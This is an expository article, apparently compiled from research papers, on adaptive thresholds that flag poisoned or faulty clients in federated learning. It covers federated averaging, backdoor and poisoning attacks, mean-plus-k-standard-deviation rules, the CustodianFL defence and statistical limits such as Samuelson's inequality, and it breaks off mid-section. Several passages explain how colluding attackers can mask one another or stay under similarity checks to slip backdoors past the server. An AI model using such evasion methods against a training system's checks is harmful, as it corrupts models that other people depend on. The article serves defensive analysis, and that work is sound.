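# Adaptive thresholds for flagging anomalies in federated training

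## Federated training and why the server needs a threshold

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or in separate organisations. A central server coordinates the training, and the devices or organisations, called clients, carry it out on their own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photos and typed text would improve a model but are often too private to upload. Later applications include Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's voice assistant Siri and a risk-prediction service at the bank WeBank, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

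Federated training keeps each client's data private, which also makes it hard to notice a dishonest or broken client. The server cannot see the data, so it cannot check the training directly. It can instead compute a numerical score from what the client returns and flag the client when the score passes a threshold. The operator chooses a fixed threshold before training starts, while the server recomputes an adaptive threshold from the training run as it proceeds.

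### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server picks a random fraction of the clients at the start of a round and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes and in small random batches, and returns the result. The difference between the model it returns and the model it received is the client's update. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each client by its number of training examples:

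$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w^{i}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{i}_{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $n_i$ is the number of examples the client has, and $n$ is the sum of $n_i$ over the clients in the round.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples. They return 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, so their updates are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. Weighted by number of examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), the average update is +0.35, and the next round starts from 2.35. A real model has millions of parameters or more, and the server calculates the same weighted average for each.

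If the smallest client now returns −8.0, an update of −10, the average update becomes −0.67 and the model moves to 1.33, in the opposite direction from both honest clients' updates. The averaging step does not limit how far one client can move the model. A client can also inflate its weight, because clients report their own example counts. If the client with 100 examples claims 9,100, it gets 91% of the weight. For this reason, *FLAME* (2021), which describes a defence against hidden manipulation of the model, gives every client equal weight.

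The server holds the updates and, in some systems, a small held-out dataset on which it can measure the model's loss (its error). *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) simulates a server with such a dataset, which it calls a probe set. The server does not hold the clients' examples or labels, and it cannot repeat their training. Sometimes it cannot read individual updates either, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reveals only their sum. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can hide the signals that anomaly detection needs. A defence that compares clients one by one therefore needs access to individual updates, while a defence that monitors the averaged model's held-out loss can work without it.

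### Attacks and faults

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates attacks by their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers or ruins the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor changes its output only on a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might add a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model labels them as birds, then later add the mark to any picture of a green car to cause the same mistake. An attacker can do either by corrupting the training data or by editing the update itself. Faults can also occur without an attacker, through bugs in data preparation, wrong labels or unreliable devices.

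The attacker's aim affects what a detector can pick up. Successful untargeted poisoning will raise the held-out loss, but a successful backdoor may barely change it, because the model still responds normally to ordinary inputs. Faults can disrupt training as severely as attacks. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) describes catastrophic training failures that occur when the averaged update is too large. The average can be that large only if at least one client's update is large, which can happen without an attacker.

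### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients return different updates, mainly because their data differ, and this makes anomalies harder to detect. A phone holds its owner's photos and phrases, and some people use an app far more than others. Clients whose data come from different distributions are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed").

Local training widens the gap, because each step on a client's own data pulls the model towards what suits that client, and a client usually takes many steps before it reports back. The random order of the batches adds noise, so one client training twice from the same starting point would return two different updates. Participation also varies. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and noted that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug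 in at different times. The mixture of data behind a round can therefore shift with the hour, even when every client is honest. Dang and colleagues warn that under severe heterogeneity, honest updates "may already appear as outliers".

Experimenters usually create this variety by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients. The standard tool is the Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are lists of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to give each of 100 clients 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The parameter α controls how much the clients differ. Every client gets the same mixture of classes as α approaches infinity, and only a single class as α approaches zero. With five clients per round and one pass of local training, the accuracy of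 federated averaging fell to around 35% when the clients' data was most skewed. The training error also became more volatile, which matters for any detector that looks for a jump in the loss. More local training raised the variance of the clients' updates.

A false alarm rate reported at α = 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the data was split, because the same α can produce different degrees of heterogeneity. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), clients hold only two or three classes at 0.05 and a more balanced mixture at 5. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA* gives each class the full α, so with ten classes a value of 0.5 in the latter matches a value of 5 in the former. Each class then makes up 10% of a client's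 data on average. At α = 0.5, the standard formula for the Dirichlet variance gives that share a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in *Rethinking LoRA* and 24 in Hsu and colleagues' method, compared with 30 when every client holds a single class. *Recovering Labels* instead splits each class among the clients, which also gives them different amounts of data.

### Why a fixed cut-off fails

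The simplest score for an update is its norm, or length as a vector, and the simplest defence is a fixed limit on that norm. Privacy researchers found early that this limit is hard to choose. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep any one user's influence small by clipping, or scaling down, every update above some limit. They concluded in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* that no good limit can be set in advance, because the norms depend on the model, the loss function, the amount of data per device and the clients' learning rate, among other things.

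Andrew and colleagues measured the norms on six federated tasks, recording the lowest 10th percentile and the highest 90th percentile seen during training. The range was 0.30 to 1.6 for a next-word predictor, 0.25 to 3.6 for a model trained on Shakespeare, and 16 to 135 for one task built on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Across all six tasks the norms ran from 0.22 to 135, a factor of about 600. That is just under three orders of magnitude, though the paper gives it as four.

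An operator could measure the range of update norms for one task and set a fixed threshold from it, but the norms also change during training. *FLAME* reports that honest updates on three datasets became smaller in later rounds. If, for example, honest norms start near 3 and end near 0.5, a threshold of 4 raises no false alarms early on but later lets through a malicious update seven times the honest size. A threshold of 1 would catch that update but would also flag every honest client at the start. A preset schedule of falling thresholds would not suit every task. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) shows norms on six tasks following differently shaped curves, some rising and some falling.

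Held-out loss has the same problem. It is high at the start of any run and falls as the model learns, so a poisoned model late in training can have a lower loss than an unpoisoned one had in the first rounds.

Recomputing the limit accounts for the changing scale, but someone still has to choose the rule for computing it. In the privacy setting, that means choosing a quantile of the norms, such as the median. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at a fixed quantile leaves a bias that further training does not remove.

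### Comparing across clients and comparing across rounds

An adaptive threshold needs a reference for what is normal, which can be either the other clients in the same round or earlier rounds. Clients in the same round all start from the same model, so the stage of training affects their scores alike and the threshold moves with them. A common rule flags any score more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the round's mean. The server can also compare the current round with earlier ones, for instance by flagging a held-out loss that rises above its recent moving average by more than its usual variation.

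*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines a spatial perspective, which compares updates within a round, with a temporal one, which compares them across rounds. Within a round, the server measures how closely each pair of updates agrees in direction and sorts the updates into two groups. If the groups are dissimilar enough, it discards the smaller one. It then compares the combined update with a moving average of past combined updates. If the two point in opposite directions or at right angles, the server discards the whole round. If they agree only partly, it takes a smaller step.

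They added the comparison across rounds because a comparison among clients relies on an honest majority, which a random selection of clients does not always contain. They tested with about 34% of clients malicious. If a server draws ten clients a round from a large population with that share, six or more will be malicious in about 8% of rounds. In those rounds, the honest clients are the outliers. A client may also behave well for weeks before an attacker takes it over.

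A server that relies on each client's history may not see every client often enough. Behfar and Mortier show that if clients take part in each round independently with probability $q$, the chance that a client appears fewer than $m$ times in $T$ rounds is at least $1 - qT/m$. With a 5% chance of taking part, 50 rounds, and a detector that needs five observations, a client has at least a 50% chance of having too short a record. The exact binomial probability is about 90%. A record of the whole round, such as the loss of the averaged model, has no such gaps, but the server can't tell from an alarm which client caused it.

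Recent defences combine the two references in different ways. *STAR-FL* (2026) compares each client's new update with a moving average for that client, to catch attackers who poison only every third round. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) looks for abrupt spikes in the losses that clients report. The defence FedMAST, in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), scores the clients in a round, then compares the accepted clients, as a group, with a moving average of earlier rounds. It flags the group if the distance is above 0.3, so the reference adapts but the cut-off stays fixed. Behfar and Mortier train several replicas of the model on different samples of clients. They compare the replicas with one another within a round, and each replica's held-out loss with its past losses.

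Instead of using a threshold, some defences always split the clients into two groups and remove the smaller one. *FLAME* argues that when there is no attack, this removes honest clients and makes the model less accurate. A threshold can let every client pass, which is a large part of the case for using one, since most rounds in most deployments are presumably free of attacks.

### Counting the errors

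A threshold can go wrong in two ways, by flagging honest updates or by passing malicious ones. Suppose a server has scored 1,000 updates, of which 100 were malicious:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest updates | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The missed detection rate is the share of malicious updates that pass, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest updates that the server flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the missed detection rate, or leaves either one unchanged. The same definitions apply when the items are clients or whole rounds.

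Precision depends heavily on the share of updates that are malicious. With the two error rates above, it rises to 89% when that share is 34%, as in the experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues. At 1% it drops to 14%, and about six in seven flags fall on honest clients. Li, Liu and colleagues say that production systems usually keep faulty and malicious clients below 1%, and that they chose the higher share to show their method to better advantage. *TinyGuard* (2026), which describes a lightweight detector, reports a precision of about 0.80, but that figure depends on the mix of clients in its tests and doesn't count the attackers the detector missed.

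The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on the share of attackers or on any threshold. If two malicious updates score 5 and 2 and three honest ones score 1, 3 and 4, the malicious update scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5.

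The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't be used to judge whether a threshold is well chosen. A detector whose scores separate attackers from honest clients perfectly has an AUC of 1 even if its threshold is so high that it never flags anyone. Behfar and Mortier use the AUC to test their first hypothesis, that comparing replicas detects poisoning better than rival methods do. Any result from that test is evidence about the scores, not the threshold. Their other measure, the number of rounds before the system raises an alarm, does depend on the threshold.

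## Thresholds from the mean and standard deviation of one round's distances

A server can compare the clients in a round by measuring how far each client's model lies from a reference model, then flagging the clients that lie unusually far out. The distances themselves determine what counts as unusual. The rule has five steps:

1. Choose a reference model $w_{\text{ref}}$, usually the global model that the server sent out at the start of the round.
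2. For each client $i$, compute the distance $d_i = \lVert w_i - w_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two models' parameters.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $n$ distances:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\mu)^2}{n-1}}$$

4. Flag every client whose distance is greater than $\mu + k\sigma$.
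5. Average the models of the remaining clients to get the next global model.

Suppose nine honest clients have distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious client has a distance of 3.0. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.64. With k = 2 the threshold is 2.49, so the server removes the malicious client and keeps the other nine.

When the reference is the model that the server sent out, the distance is the norm of the client's update. The rule then caps this norm at a limit that the server recomputes every round, and it ignores the update's direction. A client that reverses its honest update therefore gets the same score.

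The test is one-sided, flagging only large distances. A client with a small distance has hardly changed the model, so including it in the average can do little damage, and it may have had little data to train on. However, a client that skips training and returns the server's own model always passes, because its distance is zero. Including it doesn't push the model in a harmful direction, but it dilutes the other clients' updates.

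### CustodianFL

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) built a full defence around this rule. Han, Wu and colleagues presented a later version, CustodianFL, at a 2026 workshop of the security symposium NDSS. The server measures distances from the previous round's global model, which it averaged only from the clients it accepted. The first round has no such model, so the server uses an older method, m-Krum, to pick the half of the clients' models that lie closest to their neighbours, and measures distances from their average.

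The server compares only the second-to-last layer of each model, which has 7,936 of the roughly 1.2 million parameters in Han and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten characters. They chose that layer because its norm is larger than that of most other layers, and they take a large norm as a sign that the layer represents the model well. Using one layer also reduces the computation needed for a cryptographic proof that lets clients confirm that the server ran the test correctly without seeing each other's models. Even for this one layer, the proof takes 33 seconds to generate. However, an attacker can alter the other layers without changing the score.

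An attacker who knows the method can also exploit the reference, because every client receives the global model. To counter such an attacker, Han and colleagues replace the reference with an m-Krum estimate from the current round's models and compare all the parameters. In their tests of this variant, which by default made 40% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed close to that of an attack-free run.

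The distance test doesn't run in every round. The server first computes the cosine similarity between each client's new model and two references, the last global model and the client's own previous model:

$$\cos(w_i, w_r) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_r}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_r \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the two models point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If any client's similarity to either reference falls below a threshold γ, the server runs the distance test. Otherwise it averages all the clients' models. The server always runs the distance test in the first round. If a client has missed recent rounds, the server can compare it with the global model alone.

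The NDSS abstract by Han and colleagues describes the second stage as a further examination of the suspicious clients. In the algorithm, however, the distance test covers every client in the round, so an honest client that passed the cosine check can still be excluded because another client failed it.

Han and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 with ten clients, four of them malicious. The check succeeded close to 100% of the time against attacks that corrupt the weights directly. At γ = 0.5 it succeeded at least 93% of the time in every case, including against backdoors. They report a single success rate, which doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms in clean rounds.

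A γ of 0.5 is a loose limit, since it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. By trigonometry, a client's model can only reach that angle from the last global model if its update in the chosen layer is at least 87% as long as the global model's weights in that layer. Random weights can easily differ that much, but an attacker who makes smaller changes may never trigger the distance test.

### The test of k

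Han and colleagues call their second stage the 3σ rule, after the convention of treating anything more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, but the multiplier they chose is much smaller. They tried 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on three tasks: recognising handwritten characters, classifying small pictures, and predicting text from Shakespeare. Each of the 100 rounds had ten clients, four of them malicious, for a total of 400 malicious submissions and 600 honest ones. They say they use ten clients by default because practical deployments typically have fewer than ten, especially between businesses.

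They scored each multiplier with a modified form of precision. Here TP is the number of malicious submissions that the server flagged and FP is the number of honest ones it flagged:

$$\frac{TP}{TP + FP + 400}$$

The extra 400 in the denominator is the total number of malicious submissions, so the highest possible score is 0.5. The best multiplier was k = 0.5. It reached the maximum score against clients that randomly altered their weights, so the server caught all 400 malicious submissions and flagged none of the 600 honest ones. Han and colleagues used k = 0.5 in their other experiments unless they stated otherwise.

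This measure favours small multipliers because it penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm. A rule that misses 200 of the 400 malicious submissions and makes no false alarms scores 0.33, the same as a rule that catches all 400 but also removes 400 of the 600 honest submissions. An operator who wants to keep honest clients would not treat those results as equal. The test also contained no clean rounds, where a small multiplier causes most of its harm.

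### How many honest clients the rule flags

If honest scores follow a normal distribution, k alone determines the false alarm rate, which is the area under the curve more than k standard deviations above the mean. About 0.27% of scores fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, and a one-sided test with k = 3 flags only the upper half of these, about 0.135%.

Without assuming a normal distribution, the server can still rely on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation:

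$$P(d \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

The table applies both of them to 10,000 scores, from 100 honest clients over 100 rounds with no attackers. It treats the mean and standard deviation of the honest scores as known. A server has to estimate them, so its rates will differ somewhat, especially with few clients.

| k | False alarm rate if scores are normal | Expected false flags | Cantelli's limit on the rate | Limit on expected false flags |
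|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 3,085 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1,587 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 668 | 30.8% | 3,077 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 228 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 62 | 13.8% | 1,379 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 13.5 | 10% | 1,000 |

At k = 3, the normal distribution predicts about 14 false flags, while Cantelli's inequality allows up to 1,000. Only an unusual distribution would reach that limit, with a small group of clients all having the same high score and everyone else having the same low one. Real scores will usually produce a number of false flags between these two figures, but the server can't tell where in that range without knowing more about its clients.

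*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) applies the same rule to a different score and cites Cantelli's inequality to support it. The server feeds random noise to each client's model and records how strongly the units in each layer respond. A second network, trained on the global model's responses, reconstructs the client's responses, and its error is the score. The paper notes that the inequality supports the form of the threshold but doesn't guarantee that every flagged model is malicious.

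Cantelli's inequality also applies to the round's own scores, so it limits how many clients the rule can flag in any round, including malicious ones. With ten clients and k = 1.5, the rule can flag at most three, so it could not have caught all four attackers in Han and colleagues' test. At k = 3, it can't flag any of the ten.

Han and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee of their own. Assuming normal scores, they show that the probability of flagging an honest client is at most

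$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,k}\,e^{-k^2/2}$$

The paper notes that this bound falls exponentially as k grows. At k = 3 it is 0.15%, close to the exact value. At k = 0.5, the paper's setting, it is 70%, so the guarantee offers honest clients very little protection.

### Why k = 0.5 needs the cosine check

In the earlier example with ten clients, k = 0.5 works well during an attack and badly without one. With the malicious client at a distance of 3.0, the threshold is 1.52. The server removes the attacker and keeps all the honest clients, whose largest distance is 1.2. If an honest client with a distance of 1.0 replaces the attacker, the mean falls to 1.0 and the standard deviation to 0.12. The threshold drops to 1.06, and the server removes three of the ten honest clients.

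The attacker had raised the threshold far enough to keep the honest clients from being flagged. When nobody attacks, the threshold is just above the honest clients' average distance, so it removes those with the largest distances, about 31 of 100 clients every round. The objection in *FLAME* to always discarding the smaller of two groups also applies here.

The cosine check prevents these false flags only in clean rounds where it finds nothing suspicious. If scores are normal and the distance test runs in every round, k = 0.5 produces about 3,085 false flags in 100 clean rounds of 100 clients, and k = 2 produces about 228. The cosine check must therefore trigger the distance test in no more than about 7% of clean rounds for k = 0.5 to produce as few false flags as k = 2 without the check.

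That gets harder as the number of clients grows, because a single low similarity is enough to trigger the test. Suppose each honest client independently has a 1% chance of falling below γ in a given round. The server would then run the distance test in about 10% of clean rounds with ten clients and 63% with 100, so with 100 clients the check would save little. Han and colleagues ran their method with up to 100 clients, but 40% of them were malicious, so that experiment doesn't measure how often the test would run in clean rounds.

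They also varied the number of rounds with an attack, from 10 to all 100, and found little loss of accuracy. This test is more relevant, since most rounds in the lightest setting had no attack. But accuracy is a weak measure of false alarms, because a model can often learn well even when a third of its honest clients are wrongly excluded.

### Using the mean itself as the threshold

In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) described an earlier detector with an even lower threshold and no preliminary check. It flags every update whose score is above the round's mean, which is the same rule with k = 0. They argued that attackers couldn't learn the threshold in advance because the server computes it only after receiving every update.

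They score each client by the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on model weights recorded during ordinary centralised training, so it reconstructs normal weights well and unusual ones badly. Because its input is a random sample of individual parameters, the network can detect a reversed update that would not show up in a norm.

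The server selected 100 clients in each round. In attacks meant to ruin the model, 30 or 50 of them were malicious, and in backdoor attacks 20 or 30 were. Li, Cheng and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malicious clients caught, of 0.97 to 1.00 for added noise and reversed updates and 0.87 to 1.00 for backdoors. With 30 attackers, an F1 of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught them all but also flagged nine honest clients, or that it missed seven and flagged no honest clients. They trained the autoencoder on the test portions of the same datasets, which probably match the clients' data more closely than anything most operators could obtain.

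The mean works as a threshold in these tests because many of the clients are attackers. If malicious scores are higher than honest ones by Δ, and 30% of clients are malicious, the mean lies 0.3Δ above the honest average, which leaves a wide margin when Δ is large. With one attacker among 100 clients, the mean lies only 0.01Δ above the honest average, and the server will flag close to half the honest clients unless Δ is very large. With no attackers, at least one client is always above the mean unless all the scores are equal. If the scores are symmetric, half the clients are above it, which comes to 5,000 false flags in the table's setting.

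Li, Cheng and colleagues tested their rule with only honest clients and found a negligible loss of performance compared with ordinary federated averaging. The rule must still have removed clients in practically every round, probably a large share of them. The result suggests that the remaining clients were similar enough to the removed ones that the average barely changed. It doesn't show that the false alarm rate was low, and a client with rare data could lose its influence on the model without much effect on overall accuracy.

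### Whether the scores are normal

The false alarm rates in the table's second column depend on honest scores following a normal distribution across the clients in a round, which Han and colleagues try to prove. They start from the $d$ coordinates of the difference between one client's model and the reference. If these are independent normal variables with the same standard deviation, the sum of their squares is close to normal when $d$ is large, because it adds many independent terms (the central limit theorem). The distance is the square root of that sum, and is then close to normal too. Measured in units of that standard deviation, the distance has a mean of about $\sqrt{d - 1/2}$ and a variance of about 1/2.

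This describes how one client's distance would vary if the client redrew its coordinates many times. The rule depends on how distances vary across clients, which differ in their data and in how much they train. If the coordinates of client $i$ have a typical size $s_i$, its distance is close to $s_i\sqrt{d}$, so the distribution of distances across clients has nearly the same shape as the distribution of the sizes $s_i$. The proof does not establish that shape, and adding more coordinates only makes each client's distance a more precise measure of its own $s_i$.

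The proof also implies that honest clients' distances vary implausibly little. For the layer with 7,936 parameters, it gives a mean distance of 89.1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so nearly all honest clients' distances would be within about 2.5% of the mean, however different their data.

In an example with 100 honest clients, 90 have distances around 1.0 and ten have distances around 2.0 because they train for longer. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall mean and standard deviation are 1.1 and about 0.32, so the threshold at k = 2 is about 1.73. The server flags practically all of the second group in every round, which makes the false alarm rate 10% instead of 2.3%. Over 100 rounds, the ten clients receive a total of about 1,000 flags, while the other 90 receive almost none.

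*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) gives some evidence that such differences persist. In its experiment, one of ten clients had data altered by noise, rotation or blurring. Each client's score measured how differently its model and the global model organise their inputs, not the distance between their parameters. The altered client scored well above the others round after round, while the regular clients' scores tended to settle. The score of a client like this is not a new random draw from a common bell curve each round, and the client may be honest.

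Han and colleagues also apply the central limit theorem to the clients themselves, arguing that even heterogeneous models are nearly normally distributed when there are at least 30 clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages, and the rule tests individual scores. Those can stay skewed even when the average score of 30 clients is nearly normal. Han and colleagues use ten clients by default, and for groups smaller than 30 they cite the noise of local training and their own experiments.

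The shape of the distribution matters most at large multipliers. In an exponential distribution, which has mostly low scores and a long upper tail, 22% of scores lie above the threshold at k = 0.5, compared with 31% in a normal distribution. At k = 3 the share is 1.8%, about 14 times the normal figure, and the table's setting would produce 183 false flags instead of 13.5. An operator who chooses k = 3 expecting almost no false alarms is therefore relying on the upper tail, where the argument for normality is weakest.

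Attackers that send random weights are so far from the honest clients that they would stand out whatever the shape of the honest distribution, so the perfect result against them doesn't show whether honest scores are normally distributed.

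## How extreme updates raise the threshold meant to catch them

The server computes the threshold from the same scores it tests. A malicious client with a large distance raises the mean and standard deviation, which raises the threshold it has to stay under. Statisticians call this masking, because outliers that inflate the measures of what is normal can hide themselves or one another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites discussions of it from as early as 1974.

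In the earlier example, nine honest clients had distances between 0.8 and 1.2 and an attacker had a distance of 3.0. The honest clients alone would give a threshold of 1.24 at k = 2. Including the attacker doubles it to 2.49, which still catches the attacker. At k = 3 the threshold is 3.13, and the attacker passes. The attacker would also pass at any greater distance, because the threshold rises too, to 31.4 for a distance of 30 and about 315 for a distance of 300.

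### The ceiling on a single score

The attacker can't be caught at k = 3 because a score can only lie a limited number of standard deviations from a mean that includes it. Suppose one of n scores lies a distance D above the mean. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −D. Their squares add up to at least D²/(n − 1), which happens when they are all equal. The sum of all the squared deviations is (n − 1)σ², so

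$$(n-1)\sigma^2 \ge D^2 + \frac{D^2}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}D^2, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{D}{\sigma} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With ten clients, no score can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean when both statistics are computed from all ten scores, so a three-standard-deviation rule can never flag anyone. With 11 clients, the limit is 3.02, which makes a flag possible but unlikely, because the attacker's score would have to lie more than 31 standard deviations above the honest clients' mean, using the standard deviation of the honest scores alone. With three scores, as when a server compares three replicas of the model, the limit is only 1.15.

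The result is called Samuelson's inequality, after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1968. Goroncy and Rychlik (2006), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, credit statisticians of the 1930s with finding it earlier, and Jensen (1999), in *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory*, traces an equivalent result about polynomials to 1880. Samuelson computed the standard deviation by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes the ceiling √(n − 1). With ten clients the ceiling is exactly 3, so a rule that flags only scores above three standard deviations can never flag a client under either convention.

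The ceiling can go unnoticed. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, studied more than 600,000 disk drives in groups of 14, scoring each disk by how far its usage lay from its group's mean. No score exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the ceiling for a group of 14.

### The ceiling on a group

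Several attackers with similar scores mask one another even more strongly. Suppose m of the n scores all lie at least D above the mean. Their deviations add up to some total S, which is at least mD, and the other n − m deviations add up to −S. The squares are smallest when the scores within each group are equal, which gives

$$(n-1)\sigma^2 \ge \frac{S^2}{m} + \frac{S^2}{n-m} = \frac{n\,S^2}{m(n-m)} \ge \frac{n\,m\,D^2}{n-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{\frac{(n-m)(n-1)}{nm}}.$$

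Chamness and Traylor give the same formula but state it as a limit on every score in a sample with m outliers. They prove it only for equal outliers, and when the outliers differ, the largest one's score can exceed the limit. The limit does hold for the m-th largest score, so the m high scores can't all exceed it. Jensen attributes this result to Boyd and Hawkins, who published it separately in 1971.

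For four attackers among ten clients, the ceiling is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the six honest clients score 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the four attackers all score 3. The mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.04, so the attackers lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, just under the ceiling.

| k | Threshold | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged |
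|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 0 | 0 |

Measured against the six honest clients alone, the attackers' scores lie 14 standard deviations from the mean. More extreme scores would not help the server catch them either. If the attackers all scored 300, the threshold at k = 1.5 would be about 352, so none of them would be flagged.

This explains why a small multiplier performed best in the test by Han and colleagues, where four of ten clients were malicious in every round. At k = 1.5 the rule can flag at most two clients in a round of ten. Cantelli's inequality gives a limit of three, but the bound is slightly loose here because σ uses the divisor n − 1. At k = 2 or 2.5 the rule can flag at most one client, and at k = 3 none. Their modified precision therefore could not exceed 0.33 at k = 1.5, 0.2 at k = 2 or 2.5, or zero at k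 = 3, whatever the model, the data or the attack. Only k = 0.5 and k = 1 could reach the maximum of 0.5.

If the four attackers have identical scores, the server catches them all at k = 1 only if they lie more than 2.4 honest standard deviations above the honest mean, while at k = 0.5 a gap of 0.7 is enough. Han and colleagues also compared their defence with others against clients that sent random or all-zero weights. They made only 10% of the clients malicious in that comparison and apparently kept k = 0.5. The server can catch a single attacker among ten with a multiplier of up to 2.85, so the comparison didn't require such a low threshold.

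Attackers can also use unequal scores to protect one another. If one of the four attackers scores 30 and the others still score 3, the mean rises to 4.5. The server can catch the attacker at 30, but the other three are now below the mean and pass at any multiplier, even k = 0.

Honest clients can also raise the threshold. In the earlier example with 100 honest clients, ten had distances around 2.0 because they trained for longer, and the threshold at k = 2 was 1.73. Without those ten, it would be about 1.2. An attacker at 1.7 would pass, although it is seven standard deviations above the mean of the other 90 clients.

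### Why no single multiplier works

The group ceiling sets the highest multiplier that could catch every attacker, and the table below gives that limit for several shares of attackers. The last column gives the share of honest clients that the same multiplier would flag in a round without an attack, assuming scores are normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation.

| Malicious share | Ceiling with 10 clients | Ceiling with 100 clients | False alarm rate in a clean round at the 100-client ceiling |
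|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.85 | 2.98 | 0.14% |
| 20% | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.3% |
| 30% | 1.45 | 1.52 | 6.4% |
| 40% | 1.16 | 1.22 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 16% |

These false alarm rates are the best case, because a group reaches the ceiling only when the scores within each group are identical. Real scores vary, so the server needs a lower multiplier, which flags more honest clients. To catch a 40% attack, an operator must accept false alarms for at least one honest client in nine in every clean round, unless another check keeps the test from running. If the operator instead chooses k = 3 to avoid those false alarms, the server can't catch attackers with equal scores who make up 10% of the clients.

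Adding clients helps only if the number of attackers stays the same. Solving the formula for n shows that catching all m attackers takes about m(1 + k²) + 1 clients, which at k = 3 is 11 for one attacker and 41 for four. Chamness and Traylor use this calculation to choose a sample size, but their worked example wrongly gives 55 for five outliers and a cut-off of 4, when their formula gives 86. With 55 scores, the ceiling is only 3.13. If the attackers control a fixed share p of the clients, the ceiling approaches but never exceeds √((1 − p)/p) as n grows.

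### Leaving the tested client out

One remedy is to test each client against the mean and standard deviation of the other n − 1 scores, so that a client can't raise its own threshold. This works well against a single attacker. In the example with nine honest clients and an attacker at 3.0, the honest scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which puts the attacker 16 standard deviations above the mean. If the calculation included the attacker's own score, it would be only 2.8 standard deviations above.

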